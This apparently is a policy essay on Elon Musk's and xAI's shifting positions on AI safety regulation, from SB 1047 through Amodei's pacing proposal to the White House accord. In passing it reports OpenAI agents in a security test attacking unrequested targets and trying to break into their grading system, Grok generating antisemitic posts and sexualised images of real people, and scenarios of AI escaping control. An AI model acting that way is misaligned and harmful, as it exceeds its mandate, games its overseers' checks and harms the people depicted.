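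### Do the lawsuits contradict the endorsement?

The two laws that xAI challenged have little in common with SB 1047. AB 2013 applies to small developers as well as large ones, and concerns a model's training data rather than what the model might do. SB 1047 did not require developers to disclose their training data, and it let them redact trade secrets from what they published. The Colorado act concerns unfair treatment of individuals. Neither law would require a company to test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Someone could consistently support SB 1047 and oppose both of these laws.

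xAI's arguments are harder to reconcile with Musk's endorsement of SB 1047. If developing a model is protected expression, the bill's ban on releasing a dangerous one would also have restricted expression. Its requirement to publish a safety protocol would have compelled speech. If a state may not regulate AI companies based elsewhere, California could not have applied the bill to most developers outside its borders. A court could still have upheld SB 1047, because preventing mass deaths is a stronger justification than informing consumers. But a broad victory for xAI would have made it easier to challenge every state safety law, including any future version of SB 1047.

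Lawyers commonly plead every argument that might succeed, so the complaints may be weak evidence of what Musk believes. xAI also did not use these arguments against SB 53, which requires publication and applies to developers outside California. Still, xAI was willing to risk damaging the legal basis for state safety laws in order to avoid duties it disliked.

### xAI's practice against SB 1047's duties

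A developer that wanted SB 1047's precautions could have adopted most of them voluntarily after the veto. xAI had already promised something similar in May 2024, when it signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul and agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks.

xAI published its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) on 10 February 2025, a week before Grok 3 was released. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover Grok 3, xAI's first model that would have been subject to SB 1047. The company promised an update within three months, but the finished version (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, more than three months after that deadline.

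xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, the usual safety report on a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results. xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, six weeks after the release. SB 1047 would have required a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of release.

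The December 2025 framework was more specific. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test. That is a fairly loose limit. Someone who asked 20 such questions of a model that answered exactly 5% of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

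xAI's limit for dishonesty was even looser. A model could pass if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

xAI (2026) issued a new framework on 30 June, which used much of the European code's terminology. It made safety evaluation a precondition of public release and said the company would go ahead only if it judged the risks acceptable. But the section on acceptable risk replaced the earlier numerical limits with "risk tiers", safety margins and an overall judgement. The promise was therefore stronger than before, but outsiders had less chance of telling whether xAI had broken it.

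The table compares these documents with SB 1047's main duties. It also draws on the Future of Life Institute index, which assessed Grok 4.1 and used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Precaution | SB 1047 | xAI in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required before training a covered model | Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025, revised in December 2025 and June 2026 |
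| Testing before release | Required, with records that would let outsiders repeat the tests | Tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks; Grok 4's results came six weeks late, and Grok 4.1's card had no results on automating AI research |
| Outside testing | Not strictly required before release | The December framework mentions independent tests of cyber abilities; Grok 4.1's card names no outside testers |
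| Outside audit | Required every year from 2026 | None found |
| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours | No commitment found as of early June; the framework of 30 June promises reports where the law requires them |
| Shutdown | Full shutdown must be possible | xAI says it may temporarily shut down a system in an emergency |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Required | Anonymous internal reporting and a promise of no retaliation, but no published whistleblowing policy |

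xAI did improve. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters meant to block requests about biological and chemical weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) added an assessment of harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, reports results for the version that users actually received unless it states otherwise, which matters because a developer can change a model between testing and release.

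The timing suggests that regulation caused some of this. xAI updated its framework two days before SB 53 took effect, and again a month before the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It was late when the only deadline was its own. Musk had argued since 2014 that AI companies need a regulator, and xAI is a fairly good example of why they do.

### Two failures on X

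Grok's public failures show how xAI's safeguards worked in practice, though neither of the main ones involved catastrophic risk. On 8 July 2025, after a change to its software, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI released Grok 4 the next day.

The second failure came at the turn of the year, just as xAI published its December framework, when X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. The Future of Life Institute cites one estimate of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, and another of about 3 million in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 that depicted children. On 4 January xAI warned that it would punish users who made illegal content. It did not announce technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from producing sexualised images of real people until 15 January, and reporters found that people could still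 make them in the separate Grok app.

SB 1047 would not have covered these images. But the framework had described X as a strength because xAI could watch Grok's conversations there and respond quickly to risks. Grok was posting the images publicly on X, and the company took at least 11 days after its first statement to block them. Someone using Grok privately to plan an attack would probably be harder to notice.

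### A failing grade from former allies

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F overall in July 2026, with a score of 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI had received a D in the previous edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh out of nine companies. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. xAI's best grades were Ds, for its safety framework and information sharing. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and nothing linking a failed test to a decision not to release a model.

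This organisation had published the pause letter and had once received $10 million from Musk. Its seven reviewers included Stuart Russell, whom Musk had wanted as an expert witness against OpenAI, and Sneha Revanur, founder of one of SB 1047's sponsors. Their individual grades are confidential, but Musk's past support clearly did not make the panel lenient towards him.

xAI was probably doing more than the grade suggests. Five companies answered the institute's survey but xAI did not, so reviewers could judge it only by what it had published. They also assessed Grok 4.1, although the card for Grok 4.20 was already available, and finished collecting evidence before the June framework appeared. But refusing to answer questions about safety is a fair reason to mark a company down for transparency.

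### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Musk, who had signed the institute's 2023 letter, did not sign this one. The proposed ban was stricter than the 2023 letter because it had no end date, but it would not have stopped anyone from improving existing models.

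The Future of Life Institute counted six current Anthropic employees among the signatories, five from Google DeepMind, four from OpenAI and none from xAI. The chief executives of the other leading American developers did not sign either, so Musk's absence was normal for someone in his position and stands out only because he had signed the earlier letter.

Peng Zhang, the head of one frontier developer, did sign. His Chinese company, Z.ai, trailed the American leaders, much as Musk's company did in March 2023. His signature fits the theory that trailing developers ask for halts, but Musk didn't sign even though xAI was also trailing in October 2025.

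Musk may have stopped believing that a ban was possible, or even desirable. The institute's index quotes him as saying around that time that in the long term "AI's gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans". He still described AI as dangerous at his trial against OpenAI in 2026, but he was no longer willing, at least for the moment, to put his name to a proposed halt.

### Refusing to act alone

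Musk's best defence is that he would accept safety rules that bound every AI developer but would not follow them alone, just as Schelling's hockey players would not wear helmets alone but would have accepted a rule for everyone. By 2026 other AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own, in some cases because competitors might not pause too.

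The defence is convincing for outside audits of safety testing. The index found none at any of the nine companies, so xAI would have been the first to pay for one and expose its own weaknesses.

It is less convincing for outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all let external specialists examine their models before release, though sometimes on restrictive terms. Doing the same would have brought xAI into line with common practice. Cost was not a serious obstacle either. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could completely defeat GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. xAI's own reward programme covered ordinary security flaws but excluded the model's behaviour.

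The defence does not explain xAI's silence on legislation, because the laws would have bound its competitors too. Anthropic supported such laws in California and Illinois, and gave $20 million to a political group that backed AI safeguards. In the months before the index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support a slowdown if their main rivals, including those in China, verifiably took part. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Their conditions were demanding and vague, but this was the position Musk had described to the state governors in 2017. The index mentions no similar statement from xAI.

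## Musk's call to slow down in September 2026 and what followed

By the summer of 2026, Musk had lost his trial against OpenAI and conceded that Anthropic led the field. He gave little sign that he would soon call for a slowdown. Semafor's unnamed sources said that in May he helped persuade the White House to shelve an OpenAI-backed executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. In July he told an interviewer that people should "enjoy the ride". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up during a security test.

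### The meeting at Cursor

In mid-August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers. Musk joined a video meeting with Cursor's staff that day and, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing. Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, notes that The Information relied on five anonymous insiders, and says SpaceX bought Cursor to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic.

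Musk reportedly also said that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, saw no sense in his reason for needing to be first. Musk may think that if nobody can control a sufficiently powerful AI, the values its developer gives it beforehand matter enormously, and he may trust himself more than his rivals to choose them. But the belief that AI will escape control is also a very good reason to want everyone to slow down. The company had also just received an F for safety, which made it a questionable choice to build an AI that nobody could later correct.

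Musk was reasoning like a high-enmity team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes risks to keep its rivals from winning. His relations with his rivals were poor. Jon McNeill, who worked with Musk at Tesla, told Axios in March that if Musk did something, Altman would do the opposite (*AI leaders versus Elon Musk*, 2026). McNeill also sensed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "very little to no respect for Elon's ethics". In late August OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, which SpaceX owns. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* reports that OpenAI blamed a lack of trust, alleging that X and xAI had broken contracts in the past.

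### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, four weeks after the Cursor meeting, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the hacking incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei thought that a more capable swarm that behaved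 no better might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

He did not propose a pause. By "pacing" he meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
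2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever others did. Amodei warned that the second could slow American developers only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. The essay *Pause For Thought* had used the same reasoning to work out the ideal length of a halt.

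### Nine hours on a Saturday

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the order of events in Eastern time. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. About an hour later, Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." Altman posted at 12:30 p.m. that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

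Altman said in his post that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk's three-word post made no commitment, and it is unclear whether he was endorsing all three steps or only Amodei's account of the danger.

Musk's support surprised Berkowitz, who wrote that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown. This fairly describes the previous year, when Musk stayed off the superintelligence statement, but it overlooks 2023, when Axios itself listed him first among the initial signatories of the pause letter in *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Berkowitz may have meant only calls from within the industry. Still, in September 2026 Musk was returning to a position he had expressed at least twice before.

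Amodei, however, wrote that slowing down had made "little sense" in 2023. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from them in the extra time. Musk therefore endorsed an essay that dismissed the letter he had signed. Amodei's record is nearly the opposite of Musk's. Anthropic did not ask for a halt in 2023, when it was behind OpenAI, but called for restraint once it was ahead.

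### Why this case is informative

Anthropic's proposal fits the lock-in prediction that leading developers will accept limits that preserve their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company asking for restraint was winning the race, even if its chief executive's concern was genuine. The same prediction implies that a trailing developer would refuse, but Musk agreed within an hour even though SpaceXAI was behind.

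The catch-up prediction doesn't fit well either, because it applies to a halt at the leader's level, as in 2023. Amodei wanted to limit how fast all frontier developers in democratic countries progressed. If SpaceXAI had to slow down as much as Anthropic, it would not narrow the gap.

A more complex version of the rivalry theory works better because it accounts for Amodei's first worry. If a developer's AI speeds up its research, the company with the best AI may pull further ahead every month. A trailing developer would then benefit from almost any limit on speed, including one that applied to itself. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the leader starts five months ahead, roughly SpaceXAI's gap on Epoch AI's index in August. One unit is a month of progress at the normal pace.

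| After six months | Leader | Trailing developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, and the leader's AI doubles its pace | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| A limit holds both to the normal pace | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| A limit holds both to half the normal pace | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| A limit holds only the leader to half the normal pace | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Without a limit, the gap more than doubles. Even the rule that halves both companies' pace leaves the trailing developer much closer than having no limit does. So Musk had a competitive reason to want pacing if he expected Anthropic to speed up and widen its lead. He had less reason if he thought SpaceXAI could get the same boost from its own models. His prediction that Grok 4.7 would beat every current model suggests some confidence, though he could have been bluffing.

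Musk's quarrel with OpenAI seems at first sight a poor explanation for his September post, since OpenAI ended up on the same side. The order of events complicates this. Musk wrote ninety minutes before Altman did, so he was not agreeing with Altman. The essay's main example of the danger was also an OpenAI failure, which might have appealed to Musk if he held a grudge against the company. Still, he had good reason to expect that OpenAI would not be an opponent. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published a long statement in favour of mandatory national safety requirements a few days before the essay. In 2024 Musk had backed a bill that OpenAI was fighting, and in May 2026, if Semafor's sources are right, he had fought an order that OpenAI backed. Their agreement in September is hard to explain if opposing OpenAI was his main concern.

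Fear of AI easily explains the post, and the new evidence of danger explains its timing. OpenAI disclosed its models' escape after Musk recorded his "enjoy the ride" interview and before he praised Amodei. But at the Cursor meeting, which also came after the disclosure, he reportedly concluded that SpaceX had to hurry. If he was sincere both times, he was again like Schelling's hockey players, who favored a rule requiring helmets but wouldn't wear them without one.

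He may also have wanted to avoid harsher government restrictions. Berkowitz describes members of Congress demanding action before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. By comparison, a plan that let companies keep training their models was attractive to all four developers.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Late that night, Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is an industry's use of regulation for its own benefit, usually against smaller competitors.

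Amodei had partly answered this in advance. In his essay, he acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before, and he committed the company to admitting evaluators whether or not any government required it. According to Huamani, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. This is intrusive, but it does not slow anyone down. On actual limits to progress, Amodei replied that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support. That is a reasonable answer about agreements between companies, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree to hold back, but it does not explain why Anthropic couldn't slow down by itself. The usual explanation is that others would overtake it.

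Sacks's charge fits Musk less well than it fits Amodei. A rule written for regulatory capture should burden the company behind it less than its rivals. Anthropic already let outside specialists test its models and could expect a fairly easy inspection. SpaceXAI had a weaker safety record and would have had more to fix, so embedded evaluators would have been a strange way for Musk to burden his competitors.

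More broadly, few people believed any of the companies. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) identified distrust of the industry, and of safety advocates from within it, as the main barrier to oversight.

Trump rejected the idea. While visiting Ireland he blamed "negative forces", and on 14 September he called the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, argued that Musk's three words had no downside for him, and observed that neither Musk nor Altman had since defended the position they had endorsed. Grech is right that the post promised nothing. But it did have some downside, because Musk was siding with a company that Trump's allies disliked, and he ran a listed company that had pitched itself to investors largely on AI.

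On the day of Trump's attack, the All-In podcast released a conversation in which Musk discussed the significant risks of AI. According to a forum user's summary, *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review* (SmokingJoe, 2026), he proposed that the major AI companies test one another's models for safety and deception. This was a defence of outside checks, but the summary does not mention slowing down.

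### Peer review and the White House accord

Musk compared his peer-review plan to film ratings. The studios' trade association runs the rating system in the United States, and no law requires a film to have a rating. The comparison therefore suggests self-regulation, which is very different from the regulator he described to the state governors in 2017.

Peer review has some merit, because rival developers have the skills and computers to test a frontier model properly and a strong incentive to look for faults. They also have reason to exaggerate what they find. The plan would also have given SpaceXAI, a trailing developer, a close look at better models before release. OpenAI seems very unlikely to have given it an unreleased model, however. Musk had testified in April that xAI partly trained its models on OpenAI's output, and OpenAI had just cut off Cursor because it did not trust his companies.

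On 29 September, Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole arrangement.

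| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | An outside auditor, every year | Whether the developer obeys the law | Every developer of a covered model |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Independent specialists working inside the company | Safety practices, incidents, models and training | Volunteers at first; Amodei wants governments to require it |
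| Musk's peer review | Competing AI companies | Each other's models | Major AI companies |
| White House accord | Internal and outside auditors, and a board committee | Whether the company's own controls work | The six signatories, voluntarily |

The accord created no legal duties, though it said that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which covered parts of Amodei's first and second steps, but the accord set no limit on the speed of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks had suspected a bid for regulation two weeks earlier, but was pleased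 that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

For SpaceXAI, though, the accord went further than existing practice, because Musk promised an outside safety audit and the Future of Life Institute had found none there that summer. The board committee is less reassuring because Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes, so the committee's members would depend on him for their seats even if they were formally independent.

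By signing, Musk also returned to Trump's side of the argument without giving up much. Trump had spent two weeks attacking the case for pacing, and the accord let everyone support safety without endorsing pacing. Musk soon adopted the president's vocabulary as well. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*, links SpaceXAI's new name to an order that Trump signed on the day of the accord.

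On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including the evaluation group METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but found that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. If a company can name its assessors and still miss its own standard, Musk's signature alone is little evidence of what SpaceXAI will allow. It will be more useful to know who inspects SpaceXAI and what they can see.

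In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he turned his proposal into principles for a law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, and broader pacing of the frontier. He again called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". These principles test a competitor's sincerity better than the September essay does, because a law based on them would bind every developer and because it is harder to endorse a speed limit without saying what the limit should be.

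### Selling computing power to the leader

While Musk and Amodei were agreeing on the need to slow down, SpaceX was selling Anthropic much of the computing power for its growth. SpaceX's prospectus listed payments of $1.25 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found in Anthropic's October filing that two agreements would bring the total to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, or $37 billion a year, about twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Anthropic had become SpaceX's largest customer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in October SpaceX announced its first profit as a public company, and that its AI business was responsible.

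IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) puts the possible total at $120.5 billion. SpaceX would need more than three years at the full rate to earn that, and neither company has to continue that long. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can give 90 days' notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, so both could be over by the end of May. Even if Anthropic had paid the full rate from the start of October until then, SpaceX would have received less than $25 billion.

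These contracts gave Musk a reason to oppose a severe slowdown. If a halt in training led Anthropic to cut its spending with SpaceX by a tenth, SpaceX would lose about $3.7 billion a year. That is more than 180 times the roughly $20 million cost of complying with SB 1047.

Amodei's kind of pacing threatened SpaceX's income less than a pause would. Anthropic would still need chips to serve its customers, and it would need more of them for the safety research that the extra time was meant for. SpaceX might keep most of its income while its main rival's models improved more slowly. Musk could therefore have had sound commercial reasons to favour pacing and dislike a pause, and his three-word endorsement also complimented his best customer. But he doesn't seem to have guarded that relationship very carefully. By 11 November he was mocking Anthropic's fears and suggesting that it might create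 the superintelligence it was afraid of (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, 2026), though his own company might do the same.

The sales fit poorly with two of the explanations of Musk's motives. Someone trying mainly to hold back competitors would not rent the leading one enough chips to stay ahead, and fear of rapid progress would be a reason to hesitate before supplying the company progressing fastest. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX could end its supply before Anthropic's longer-term replacements arrived, so a refusal would probably have slowed Anthropic for at least some months. This weakens a defense Musk could offer, that Anthropic would have bought the capacity elsewhere.

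The money could still support a rivalry in the longer run, since it helps pay for Grok, and SpaceX avoided a long commitment. On 28 May Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." He wanted to be able to take the chips back. He gave up some of that freedom for a much larger income in the later agreements, which moved the first date for giving notice from August to January.

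From January 2027 Musk will be able to slow the leading developer without a law, a court or an agreement with OpenAI. If he moves the leased chips to Grok's training, that will look like competition. If he leaves them idle or insists on safety conditions for renewing the lease, he will be giving up billions of dollars to slow AI down, which he has not done before.
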